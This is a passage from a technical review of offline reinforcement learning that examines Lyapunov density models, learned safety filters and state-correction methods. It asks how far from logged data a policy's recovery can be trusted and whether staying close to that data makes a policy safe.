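Kang and colleagues had no objective way to decide whether a trajectory had left the data, so they used the failure rate as a proxy. The hopper fails by falling over and the simulated patient by reaching a dangerous glucose level. Because the logs consist mostly of states without failures, a failure usually means that the system has left the data. But a robot can go far from its data without falling, and the failure rate would not reflect this.

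For the hopper and the lander, Kang and colleagues also assigned very low density to the points where logged episodes ended early, lower than anything the flow had assigned to the log. They describe this as part of preparing the data for the LDM, so the density limit probably didn't benefit from it. The LDM's low failure rates on those two tasks may therefore come partly from these labels, which mark failure states. Kang and colleagues don't report such labels for SimGlucose, so it is the cleaner comparison, although its state has only two dimensions.

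### The hopper that stands still

The threshold strongly affected behaviour. Kang and colleagues set it by the percentage of logged pairs that fall below it. With the loosest setting, the hopper exploited errors in its dynamics model and fell over. With a middle setting, it hopped to the goal. With the strictest setting, it stood still, which kept it in the data but earned little reward.

The constraint works as designed in the last case. The experts in the log sometimes stopped, and a standing robot repeats almost the same state and action at every step, so standing is probably among the densest behaviours in the log. The robot can also easily keep standing forever, whereas hopping passes through many different states, each with a lower density. As the threshold rises, the set of allowed actions shrinks towards the densest behaviour that the system can sustain, whether or not that behaviour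 is useful. DASP clips its density score to avoid a similar pull towards the most common state.

Kang and colleagues describe the threshold as a way for the user to trade protection against model errors for flexibility. They found the best setting by running trials in the simulator, as with MOReL and DOSER.

### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem covers only deterministic environments. Suppose an action in a stochastic environment leads to a density of 0.5 in 95% of cases and 0.01 in the rest. Training with squared error averages the two outcomes, so $G$ settles at about $0.95\times0.69+0.05\times4.61$, or 0.89, which is well below the limit of 1.61. The planner then allows an action that takes the system out of the data one time in twenty. Errors in the learned density also weaken the guarantee, as does the density's dependence on units and coordinates.

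The guarantee does not apply to a trajectory that starts outside the control-invariant set, even if the data covers the starting state well. In the spiralling system, Kang and colleagues started a trajectory in the dense region but outside the set, and it left the dense region even though it followed the best available policy. A gust of wind or a push can put a real system in such a state.

Once an agent has left the data, $G$ also does not favour actions that lead back to it. Suppose a push leaves the agent where every action has a density of 0.01. One action returns it to a density of 0.5 at the next step, and another keeps it at 0.01 forever. The lowest density on both paths is 0.01, so both actions have a $G$ of 4.61. SDC and DASP would train the policy to go back, as long as their models were accurate in that region. An LDM is meant to keep a system in the data, so a system that might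 be pushed out also needs a method for returning.

### Filters that work from camera images

Later work has kept the idea of a filter that runs after deployment and moved it to robots that see through cameras. Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, build on control barrier functions. A barrier function $B$ is positive or zero inside the set where the system should stay and negative outside it, and the controller must choose actions that satisfy

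$$\dot B+\kappa(B)\ge0$$

where $\dot B$ is the rate of change of $B$ and $\kappa$ is an increasing function with $\kappa(0)=0$. $B$ can fall quickly deep inside the set but can't fall at all at its edge. At each moment, the filter picks the action closest to the one the original controller wanted, among those that meet this condition.

Castañeda and colleagues learn $B$ from safe demonstrations alone. To get examples of states outside the data, they take actions that an imitation of the demonstrator would rarely choose and predict one step ahead. They tested the filter on a robot in a room with an obstacle and on a simulated car in a corridor, with controllers that ignored obstacles:

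| Filter | Room: time in collision or out of bounds | Corridor: time in collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 81.0% |
| Barrier function | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Strictest limit on action density | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| Best limit on ensemble disagreement | 42.9% | 78.6% |

The density filter also interfered 1.7 times as much in the room and 2.7 times as much in the corridor. Collisions again stand in for leaving the data, this time because the demonstrations contained none. Castañeda and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee invariance, since training encourages the barrier conditions only at sampled points.

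*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) works inside a world model, a network that compresses images into a short code $z$ and predicts how the code changes. Its filter learns a value that obeys, apart from discounting,

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\Big\}$$

where $z'$ is the predicted next code and $\ell(z)$ is negative for failures. This is the LDM update with its signs reversed and a failure classifier in place of the log-density. If the value of the proposed next step is too low, a fallback policy takes over.

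The world model can be wrong where it has no data. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show a model predicting that a car will enter a region missing from its data, then jump to a safe place. A density check on the predicted code can miss this error because the code after the jump resembles those in the data. Their method, UNISafe, instead counts a transition as a failure if an ensemble's predictions for it differ too much.

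In 1,000 trials of pulling a block out of a simulated stack, the task policy failed 41% of the time on its own, 30% with the plain latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. A version that also treated ordinary randomness as uncertainty failed 18% of the time but ran out of time in 28% of trials, compared with 8% for UNISafe. It avoided failures partly by not finishing the task, much like the hopper under a strict threshold. Seo and colleagues assume that the system starts in a safe, familiar state and meets no unknown disturbances.

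Two methods from 2026 relax that assumption. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested a simulated car in a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The ensemble's disagreement stayed low there, so UNISafe didn't react in time and the car crashed. Their filter compares each prediction with what the camera then shows, and uses the worst value within a distance that grows with recent errors. LUCID, from *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026), trains the filter against adverse outcomes instead of average ones. In trials with tape on a robot's spatula, it raised success rates more than an ordinary latent filter did.

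A filter can also be too strict because its encoder discards information needed to tell safe transitions from unsafe ones. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, group similar codes and actions into cells and measure the fraction of safe transitions that share a cell with an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least that fraction of safe transitions to reject every unsafe transition in the data. In a navigation task, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels had the smallest fraction of the three designs, and its filter let the robot reach the most goals. Changing the encoder, as well as loosening the threshold, can therefore help keep such a filter from leaving the system standing still.

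### Back to offline policies

*Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee, 2026) brings the LDM back to offline reinforcement learning. Its method, SAS, uses a transformer to generate several possible future trajectories before acting. It selects the one whose lowest-density step has the highest density, then prompts the transformer with a segment of that trajectory, without retraining. This cut the rate of early termination from 54% to 46% on Walker2d medium and from 20% to 10% on Humanoid expert, but every episode on Hopper medium still ended early.

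The LDM theorem doesn't apply to SAS. SAS's formal score subtracts the density score of the current pair, so a system that stays at density 0.01 forever gets the same score as one that stays at 0.5. Han and colleagues prove a separate bound on leaving their own set, and acknowledge that their safety guarantees depend on how well the data covers the task.

*TAIL-Safe* (2026) applies similar reasoning to imitation learning. It looks for the states from which a trained policy can finish its task, a problem close to finding a control-invariant set.

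*Latent Policy Barrier* (Sun and Song, 2025) comes closest to combining a deployment-time filter with recovery. It measures the distance from the policy's encoding of the robot's current camera image to the nearest encoded image in the expert demonstrations. When this distance exceeds a threshold, it uses a dynamics model to steer the policy's next actions towards expert states. Moving back towards the data always improves the score, because the score is the distance to the data and not the worst point on a path.

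On a real belt-assembly task with varied starting positions, this raised the success rate from 55% to 75% over 40 trials. In another test, a robot started with its camera pointing away from the cup and saucer it had to handle. The unassisted policy drifted further until it hit a joint limit. The steered policy tilted the camera down until the objects came into view.

However, the dynamics model needs more than expert data. Sun and Song also trained it on hundreds of trials by imperfect versions of the policy, which could not be collected in purely offline learning. They say the method corrects only short-term, local deviations. Unlike an LDM, it has no theorem showing that the robot can stay in the data once it has returned.

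## How far from the data recovery has been tested and can be trusted

Unlike Latent Policy Barrier, a purely offline method can't use extra trials. It has to learn how to return from states its dataset doesn't cover, so it is unclear how far from the data its corrections still work.

### The argument from model accuracy

The main reason for doubt is an argument with four premises:

1. SDC, SCAS, DASP and similar methods learn their recovery actions from a learned model of the environment.
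2. The model learns only from the log.
3. A policy needs to recover in states that the log doesn't cover.
4. A model is less accurate where it has no data.

If all four are true, the recovery signal is least reliable where the policy depends on it most.

Kidambi and colleagues expect that a model fitted to a dataset with gaps won't be accurate everywhere, so their method, MOReL, penalises a policy for entering those gaps. SDC and SCAS instead rely on a learned model's predictions just outside the dataset.

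A better fit to the log doesn't show that a model's corrections are right outside it. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) points out that, for any finite training window, infinitely many processes agree to any chosen tolerance inside the window and differ arbitrarily outside it. For example, the sine function and its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial differ by at most 0.007 between −π and π, but at 2π sine is 0 and the polynomial is 11.9. With slightly noisy samples from the window, we can't tell which function produced them. Similarly, two dynamics models can fit a log equally well and lead to opposite corrections a short way outside it.

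### Replies to the argument

Zhang et al. and Mao et al. both argue that their methods predict only one step ahead, where a model is relatively accurate. This keeps errors from building up inside the model, as they can in ROMI's longer rollouts. But a one-step prediction from a state that isn't in the data is still an extrapolation, and the deployed policy applies the correction it learned from such predictions at every step.

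Another reply is that the perturbations are small, so the model never has to predict far from its training data. This makes its predictions more trustworthy, but it also means the policy learns from the model only near that data. Beyond the perturbed states, the policy's actions depend on how its own network extrapolates.

The environment may also be smooth. A leg swinging slightly further forward than it ever did in the log obeys the same equations, and its motion will be close to the logged motion. Contact with the ground is the main exception, because a foot just above the ground and a foot pressed against it respond very differently to the same motor command. This matters for recovery because a robot that needs to recover has often just landed badly.

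Kidambi and colleagues add that a model's ability to generalise depends on its state representation as well as the amount of nearby data, and that physics-based representations can work better. In the sine example, if a network receives $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ as inputs instead of $x$, every $x$ outside the window maps to a point on a circle that the training data already cover. This works because the designer knew that the function repeats. A designer may also know that joint angles repeat, but may not know how slippery an unvisited floor is.

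Some methods avoid the forward model. OSR's inverse model predicts only an action, and *CDSA* found that corrections were more stable with an inverse model than with a predicted next state. But an inverse model still takes the unlogged state as an input. A reverse model has to generate that state, and can generate impossible ones.

### When the action has a fifth of its expected effect

How much harm an inaccurate model does depends on the kind of error. Suppose an agent is a distance $g$ from the data, and the model predicts that each action moves it by exactly the commanded amount. The policy learns to command a move of $-g$, which should close the gap in one step. If only a fraction $k$ of the command takes effect outside the data, the gap after one step is

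$$g_{t+1} = (1-k)\,g_t$$

| True effect of the action, $k$ | Gap after five steps, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| 1 (the model is right) | 0% |
| 0.2 (a fifth of the expected effect) | 33% |
| 1.5 (half as much again) | 3%, after overshooting each time |
| −0.2 (a fifth, in the wrong direction) | 249% |
| 2.5 (two and a half times the expected effect) | 759%, after overshooting each time |

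The gap closes whenever $k$ is between 0 and 2. A policy can therefore still learn a useful correction from a model that is wrong by a factor of five, because the policy observes its new position at each step and corrects again. If the sign is reversed, repeating the correction widens the gap to about 2.5 times its original size.

A weak correction is also less effective against a continuing disturbance. If wind pushes the agent 0.01 further out at every step, the gap under a correction of strength $k$ settles at $0.01/k$, which is 0.05 when $k=0.2$.

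In an unstable system, getting the direction right may not be enough. Suppose the gap grows by 30% per step on its own, as a toppling robot's lean does, and the model predicts this growth correctly. The policy commands a move of $-1.3g$. With $k=0.2$, the next gap is $1.3g-0.26g=1.04g$, so the robot keeps falling, but more slowly. The argument from model accuracy is therefore strongest for systems that fall over, crash or run away if nothing corrects them.

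### What networks predict far from their data

The example assumes that the model predicts the same effect for an action outside the data as inside it. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, often behave this way. According to the survey *Hadamard product in deep learning* (2025), two-layer ReLU networks extrapolate as linear functions. Other networks level off. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) reports that networks with tanh or sigmoid units converge exponentially to a constant as inputs approach the border of the training domain.

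Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a similar pattern in networks with high-dimensional inputs such as photographs and text. As the inputs became less familiar, the predictions often moved towards the constant prediction that minimises the training loss, which for squared error is the average label. The pattern held across eight datasets and three loss functions.

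Kang and colleagues explain that unfamiliar inputs produce internal signals that line up poorly with the network's weights, so the signals shrink from layer to layer. The output then comes mostly from the network's bias terms, which don't depend on the input. One exception was a network that estimated ages from faces. Its estimates moved away from the average when speckled noise covered the pictures, possibly because it treated the rough texture as wrinkles.

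A model that predicts a constant far from the data would harm state correction more than one that understates or exaggerates the effect of actions. The SCAS model minimises squared error on the next state, so its best constant is the average next state in the log. Suppose the logged journeys run along the line $y=0$ and the agent is far above it. A model that predicts this average gives a height of 0 for every action. That height already matches the target, so the policy learns no correction. DASP might score every action well, because the predicted state resembles the data. An ensemble could fail too, since networks trained on the same log have nearly the same best constant and would agree far from the data.

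It is uncertain whether reversion happens in the models these methods use. HalfCheetah's dynamics model has only 23 inputs, far fewer than the networks Kang and colleagues studied. Reversion is more likely to be a problem for robots that act from camera images.

Later work has clarified when each pattern occurs, but neither pattern gives accurate predictions. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves bounds on extrapolation for networks with layer normalisation, which rescales their internal signals, and connects the findings of Kang and colleagues to its theory for very high-dimensional inputs. These bounds rule out extreme predictions but don't ensure correct ones. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that converging to a constant is in some respects the more dangerous failure, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling value than a prediction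 that grows without limit.

Reverting to a constant prediction on unfamiliar inputs can be useful if the constant is a cautious choice. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for naming an object in a photograph. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten classes, the average reward for naming any class is −3.5, so a network that reverts to the averages declines. In tests it declined more often as the images became less familiar, while an ordinary classifier almost never did. An inverse model trained with squared error reverts to the average logged action, which neither keeps a running robot running nor stops it. Kang and colleagues leave imitation learning, Q-learning and other multistep problems for future research.

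### A perfect model is not enough

If inaccurate models were the only problem, a perfect model would solve it. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics. Because a perfect model has no uncertainty, the penalties in methods such as MOPO and MOBILE fall to zero, and all these methods become the same algorithm. On most Hopper and Walker2d datasets it collapsed:

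| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |

This happens because these methods simulate only a few steps from each logged state. Some states can be reached only at the last simulated step, whatever the policy does. Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states. Training never updates their values, because no simulated action starts from them, so the policy learns to head for any whose values the network overestimates. ROMI avoids this problem by simulating backwards from logged states.

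Sims and colleagues confirmed the cause in a simple environment where a point moves around a plane, using imagined paths of 10 steps and real episodes of 30. Values grew without limit even with exact dynamics, and correcting them at 0.4% of the sampled states solved the problem. Their method, RAVL, trains several Q-functions and uses the lowest estimate, which keeps values down at the edge of what the imagined paths reach.

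Sims and colleagues describe the models for the main benchmarks as highly accurate and conclude that the older penalties mostly helped by accident, because model uncertainty tends to be high where edge-of-reach states lie. The collapse of an unpenalised method on D4RL is therefore poor evidence that its dynamics model was wrong, which weakens one line of evidence for the argument from model accuracy. But the reported accuracy is for the benchmarks' ordinary conditions, so it doesn't show how well a model predicts after a hard push.

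SDC and SCAS avoid the edge-of-reach problem because they use their models only to update the policy. The original MOReL is probably less exposed to the problem than MOPO, since it plans with trajectories from typical starting states instead of short branches from logged states.

### How much noise training can use

The size of the training noise determines how far from the logged data a policy is trained to recover. In GridWorld, Zhang and colleagues found that SDC failed with too little noise and got worse with too much. They explain that with little noise the policy never trains on unfamiliar states, while with a lot of noise the target is too far from the predicted next state to guide training. The second explanation concerns SDC's distance measure, so the decline at high noise doesn't show that the model's predictions had become wrong.

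Mao and colleagues train SCAS with a noise scale of 0.003. For most datasets, they first rescale the states so that each component has a standard deviation of 1, so the noise typically shifts a component by 0.3% of its standard deviation. This moves a state by about 0.2% of the typical distance between two randomly chosen logged states, which typically differ by $\sqrt2$ standard deviations in each component.

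They also varied the noise scale on four AntMaze tasks. Scales of 0.001 and 0.01 worked best, no noise worked less well, and a scale of 1 caused a large drop on every task. With rescaled states, noise of 1 moves a state by about 70% of the typical distance between two logged states, so the original next state is hardly a sensible target. The drop shows little about moderate distances, because a scale of 1 is 100 times the larger of the two best scales.

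Both studies judged the noise settings by the return. The AntMaze episodes had no added disturbance, so the setting that scored best there may not be the one that gives the best recovery. DASP used much larger noise for its shove tests than for the standard benchmark.

To test how errors in the dynamics model affect SCAS, Mao and colleagues trained it with copies of the model saved at different points in the model's training. The return rose as the model's training loss fell, then levelled off at a high score. This is the opposite of what Sims and colleagues found with MOPO, and it suggests that SCAS can benefit from better models. But the training loss measures errors on logged transitions, and two models with the same loss can differ greatly outside the data, as in the sine example. The study therefore doesn't show how sensitive SCAS is to errors in the states where it has to recover.

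A more informative study would change the model only outside the data. In a simulator, for example, researchers could keep the model exact near logged states and weaken or reverse the effect of actions elsewhere, as in the worked example.

### How far the disturbance tests go

Tests with disturbances move the robot further than the training noise does, although the papers seldom report how far. But independent random pushes, like the action noise in the SCAS tests, partly cancel out. Over 20 steps, random pushes of magnitude 0.5 typically add up to about $0.5\sqrt{20}$, or 2.2, while a steady push of 0.5 adds up to 10. A test with random noise can therefore make a method look more robust to a steady wind than it is. The logs may also already include the effects of random actions, since many came from soft actor-critic policies, which sample actions from a learned distribution.

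OSR's shove tests have the same limitation because they also use random actions. The maze with a region missing is a better test of distance, since the agent started up to 1.5 units from the edge of the remaining data.

*RAD* tests recovery by training policies on medium-replay logs and starting them in states from the random logs, where RAD performed better than the methods it was compared with. However, medium-replay logs include data from early in training, when the policy was still poor, so some of the random starting states may have been close to states in the training data. The test needs a measurement of how far the starting states were from the training data.

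*Back to the Manifold* tested its recovery method on real robots that act from camera images, a setting without the artificial smoothness a simulator can have. The method was motivated partly by unseen starting positions and external disturbances. Success on a physical task is valuable evidence that recovery is feasible, but it doesn't show how recovery changes with distance from the data.

### What the plots and scores can show

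The SDC and SCAS papers support their claims about nearness to the data partly with t-SNE plots, which arrange high-dimensional points on a page so that neighbours stay together. For each point, t-SNE turns the distances to the other points into probabilities of being neighbours, adjusting the size of the neighbourhood so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. A state far from all the others therefore still gets a full set of neighbours, and t-SNE pulls it towards them in the plot.

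Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that t-SNE can't show one point as substantially far from all the others, however extreme it is in the original data. In their experiments on real and synthetic data, t-SNE often placed distant outliers inside the main clusters.

They also show that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the possible plots unchanged. Suppose points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 10 apart. Adding 10,000 to the squared distances changes the distances to 100.0 and 100.5, yet the same plot can represent both datasets. The width of a gap in a plot is therefore weak evidence of how far a policy has strayed from the data.

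Mao and colleagues placed 50,000 logged states and 50,000 states from each of three policies in a single t-SNE plot, so all of them share one embedding. The separate patches for CQL and TD3+BC probably reflect real differences, since t-SNE preserves clusters that are sufficiently well separated. The claim that SCAS stays almost entirely within the data is less certain, because a few distant states are the detail the plot is most likely to hide. The plots in both papers also come from ordinary episodes, so they show where policies go without a disturbance, not whether they can return to the data after one.

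Return is an indirect measure too. A robot that falls at step 900 of 1,000 loses about 10% of its return, while one that falls at step 100 loses about 90%, even if both falls take the robots equally far from the data.

*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives direct evidence that staying closer to the data does not always raise return. It trained CQL at several strengths of pessimism on Cube Double, a robot-arm task, and measured how many of the policy's actions fell outside a reference region for the logged behaviour. The strength that gave the most successes was not the one that gave the fewest actions outside the region, and still stronger pessimism reduced success without keeping more actions inside it. These measurements cover actions, not states, but there is no reason to expect return to track the nearness of states any better.

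The failure rates in the tests of Lyapunov density models are also a rough proxy because they depend on the task. A wheeled robot can wander much further without failing than a Hopper can.

### Measuring recovery directly

The most direct way to measure how far a policy strays from its data is to record the distance from each visited state to the nearest logged state at every step after a disturbance. ROMI's developers averaged this distance over undisturbed episodes in a maze. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), which applies offline learning to factory scheduling, uses a related measure to check how densely a dataset covers the states a good policy visits. It computes distances in a network's internal representation instead of the raw state. Researchers would have to agree on units and encoding before using these distances to compare methods.

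A classifier trained to distinguish visited states from logged ones is less suitable. Kang and colleagues used such a classifier to score how unfamiliar a dataset was, and warn that it can give a high score to a subset of the training data. A policy that visited only the expert half of a mixed log would therefore score as unfamiliar even though it stayed within the data.

Researchers could test recovery by pushing a simulated robot with steadily increasing force and recording its distance from the logged data before the policy responds. A run would count as a recovery if that distance soon fell to a level typical of held-out logged states and stayed there. Plotting the share of runs that recover against the starting distance would show how far from the data the policy can recover and how that distance compares with the training noise. Pushes are better than arbitrary changes to the state,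 which can put a robot's limbs in positions it could never reach.

The test also needs a policy trained the same way but without the correction term, since a stable gait can return to the data by itself. The simulator can supply the true next state for any action, so researchers could use the same runs to measure how the model's error grows with distance from the data. They should check the direction of the predicted effect separately from its size, because a correction often still works when its size is wrong but not when its direction is.

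## Why returning to the data is not the same as returning to safety

Even a policy that could return to its data from any distance would be safe only if the data covered safe states. State-correction methods assume that it does. Density and distance to the data measure how often the behaviour policy visited a state, not whether harm follows from it.

### Safe states and covered states

A state is safe if some policy could still avoid harm from there. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, use a formal version of this definition. Let $h(s)$ be positive if state $s$ breaks a safety constraint, and zero or negative otherwise. Then

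$$V_h^*(s)=\min_\pi\,\max_{t}\,h(s_t),\qquad s_0=s$$

The maximum selects the worst moment on a path, and the minimum selects the policy whose worst moment is least bad. A state is safe if $V_h^*(s)\le 0$. If a car is already too close to a wall to stop, $V_h^*$ is positive even before the crash.

The maximal Lyapunov density model has the same form, with thin data in place of harm. One formula shows whether a system can stay in the data and the other whether it can stay out of trouble. The answers can differ in either direction:

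| | Covered by the log | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | A car in its lane with plenty of room to brake | A car stopped on the hard shoulder after a tyre failure, when the log holds only moving traffic |
| Unsafe | A car too close to a lorry to stop if it brakes, in a log that includes near-crashes | A car skidding faster than any car in the log |

Returning to states the data covers is a good aim for a skidding car, but it is unsafe for a car with a burst tyre on the hard shoulder (the emergency strip beside a motorway), because it means merging back into fast traffic. Data can also cover other unsafe states, such as a walking robot's falls or the last days of a treatment that was already failing.

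### What each method does on the hard shoulder

Suppose a car's tyre bursts at 110 km/h. The safe response is to slow down, steer onto the hard shoulder and stop. SDC, OSR and SCAS train a policy to undo small displacements from logged states, so the policy would steer back as soon as the car began to leave its lane. A car already stopped on the shoulder is much farther from the logged states than the noise used in training reaches, so the policy's action there depends on extrapolation. DASP's density score would favour rejoining the traffic, if its models were accurate that far from the data.

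MOReL would train the policy to avoid the shoulder. A Lyapunov density model would reject the steering action that leads there if another action kept the car in states with denser data, but it wouldn't push a stopped car back onto the road. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a pessimistic policy avoids regions where the data is uninformative, even if their true value is high.

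The choice of state variables can make this problem worse. Suppose a car has a burst tyre in the middle lane, and the log contains no burst tyres. If the state leaves out tyre pressure, the car looks exactly like thousands of logged cars, so its dangerous position counts as well covered. If the state includes tyre pressure, no steering or braking leads back to a covered state, and the nearest logged states are still those of cars in a lane. Adding breakdowns to the log would fix this example, but not hazards that nobody thought to include.

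### Does acceptable operation make covered states acceptable?

A medical log shows which treatments doctors gave often, and those treatments may not be safe. A common reply is that data from licensed drivers or qualified doctors contains only acceptable states. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) makes a similar argument for healthcare, where it expects pessimism to keep decisions to treatments with scientific evidence behind them. But a log of eighteenth-century medicine would cover bloodletting very well. If the rewards recorded the deaths accurately, a value function could learn to avoid bloodletting, but a correction term that only matches logged next states could not.

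The reply assumes that the operators behaved acceptably, which is not true of many logs. D4RL includes logs from random policies and from agents that were still learning, and the training data for safety research often includes violations on purpose. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that a log from several conflicting behaviour policies can bias the learned policy towards unsafe behaviour.

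How the operators handled failures also matters. If recording stops at a fall, the log contains the moments before it but nothing afterwards. If recording continues, the log also contains the failed states, sometimes in large numbers. For example, if a robot falls at step 200 in one of every ten 1,000-step episodes and lies still for the remaining 800 steps, 8% of the log consists of nearly identical fallen states, which are probably the densest in the data. If the operators deleted every failure, the log looks safer but may still contain the states that led to the failures.

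Finally, a state that was safe for the operator may not be safe for the new policy. $V_h^*$ assumes the best possible policy from each state. Suppose the logged drivers could brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the new policy never brakes harder than 4. At 20 metres per second, the drivers needed 25 metres to stop and the policy needs 50. With an obstacle 30 metres ahead, the drivers could stop in time but the policy would crash. Similarly, a high dose of a drug may have been safe because a nurse was watching the patient, but the log records only the dose.

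### The survival instinct

The best argument that staying near the data does bring safety comes from Li and colleagues, who show that a sufficiently pessimistic method rarely leaves the dataset's support. If the dataset also covers only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within it, the learned policy will visit only safe states with high probability. This guarantee requires no labels for harm and no correct reward.

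Suppose a log shows a car getting too close to a lorry and then crashing, and the designer deletes the crash. The log still contains the state just before the crash, but no transition out of it. A pessimistic method assigns a low value to whatever comes next, and the Bellman equation carries this low value back to earlier states, so the policy learns to keep the car away from the lorry. Imitation would copy the logged actions that led to the state before the crash. SDC would also steer a displaced car towards that state, because the logged car went there next.

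The guarantee limits a discounted probability:

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\Pr(\text{the policy has left the support by step } t)$$

This equals the expected value of $\gamma^T$, where $T$ is the step at which the policy first leaves, so late departures add very little to it, as in MOReL's theorem.

Li and colleagues also explain how a policy can perform well with the wrong reward. This requires a positive bias in the data, meaning that every policy that stays within the support and does well under the wrong reward also does nearly as well as possible under the true one. Hopper logs tend to have this bias because an episode ends when the robot falls, so the longest logged episodes are also the best. The table shows D4RL scores for ATAC, one of the two provably pessimistic methods they tested:

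| Log | Logged behaviour | True reward | All rewards zero | Random rewards | Negated rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |

On the medium log, ATAC did better with false rewards than with the true ones. The medium-replay log contains more varied behaviour, so a policy can stay within it in more ways and the reward matters more. The robot still stayed upright for about 900 of 1,000 steps with every false reward. In HalfCheetah, where all episodes have the same length, policies trained on false rewards mostly did no better than imitation.

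Two choices in the experiments helped the result. Li and colleagues tuned the strength of the pessimism separately for each log and reward using the true score in the simulator, so the true reward influenced even the agents trained on false ones. They also deleted the transitions in which the robot falls, because otherwise "the agent can stay within support by falling". Deleting them is a sensible way to meet the theorem's condition, but it requires someone to recognise a fall.

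Deleting falls from the log can also do harm. On Walker2d medium, CQL scored 81.4 with the full log and 2.1 without the falls, with correct rewards in both cases. Li and colleagues suggest that training became unstable without the signals that mark the end of an episode. SDC and OSR both learn their Q-functions with CQL, so they may not inherit the survival instinct from a log with the falls removed.

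The 2025 paper *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* tested methods on data about braking for hidden pedestrians, with the reward labels set to zero. It found that CQL and IQL lost significantly more performance than BPPO, which doesn't rely on Bellman updates in the same way. CQL and IQL were also less robust than ATAC in earlier tests by Li and colleagues. Neither result contradicts their theorem, which covers only sufficiently pessimistic methods and suitably biased data.

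### Policies that imitated their data and broke the limit

The opposite bias is also possible, and Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024), in *OASIS*, measured its effect. In one of their tasks, a simulated car earns rewards for driving around a circle and incurs a cost whenever it crosses a boundary on either side. They built "tempting" logs, in which high rewards usually come with high costs and safe journeys are rare. They then trained several methods on six such tasks, with costs scaled so that the limit is 1:

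| Method | How it stays near the data | Average cost | Tasks over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Imitates the whole log | 2.7 | 6 of 6 |
| BCQ-Lag | Restricts actions to ones like those in the log | 3.2 | 6 of 6 |
| BEAR-Lag | Keeps actions within the support of the behaviour policy | 4.4 | 6 of 6 |
| COptiDICE | Penalises differences in state-action visitation | 2.3 | 4 of 6 |

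Every method except behaviour cloning also had an explicit limit on cost. Yao and colleagues explain that pulling a policy towards the data pulls it towards an unsafe behaviour policy. Their bound on a policy's excess cost grows with the distance between the logged states and the states the best safe policy would visit, and staying closer to the log can't reduce that distance.

Yao and colleagues didn't measure how far each policy strayed from the data, so drift could have caused some of the cost. But a comparison in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes it unlikely that drift caused all of it. Behaviour cloning met the cost limit on every task when trained only on safe trajectories, and failed when trained only on high-cost ones. The algorithm was the same, so the difference came from the data.

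The pattern also holds on DSRL, a standard set of logs introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). In the comparison by Keswani and colleagues, cloning the whole log gave average safety costs of 7.7, 10.6 and 3.2 times the limit on its three groups of tasks. Kang and colleagues used the failure rate as a stand-in for leaving the data, but on logs like these a policy could fail often without ever leaving the data.

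### Weighting by value and labelling harm

SCAS gives more weight to transitions towards high-value states, which improves safety only if the reward reflects the harm. Yao and colleagues call a policy tempting if it earns more reward than the best safe policy. In a log collected from such policies, the reward doesn't reflect the harm, so weighting by reward would favour the trajectories that break the safety limit.

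Labelling the harm directly is more promising. The simplest approach is to delete the harmful transitions and rely on the survival instinct. Li and colleagues did this with 16 DSRL logs. ATAC exceeded the cost limit on seven of them and PSPI, the other provably pessimistic method, on ten. The best specialised method for each task, which trained on the full log and was given the cost limit, exceeded it on nine. Deleting harmful transitions worked about as well as these much more complicated methods, but it didn't make the policies reliably safe. On two tasks where a car drives in circles, ATAC and PSPI both incurred between five and six times the permitted cost.

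*Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024) sorts whole trajectories into desirable and undesirable ones. Neither sorting nor reweighting can supply safe behaviour that the log lacks. Yao and colleagues found that giving more weight to safe, rewarding data worked when the log covered the task fully, but not when high-reward, high-cost trajectories dominated it. Their own method, OASIS, generates new trajectories with a diffusion model conditioned on a target cost and reward. It stayed under the cost limit on all six tasks. But learned models also supply the new trajectories' actions, rewards and costs, so an error in the cost model can label a harmful trajectory as safe.

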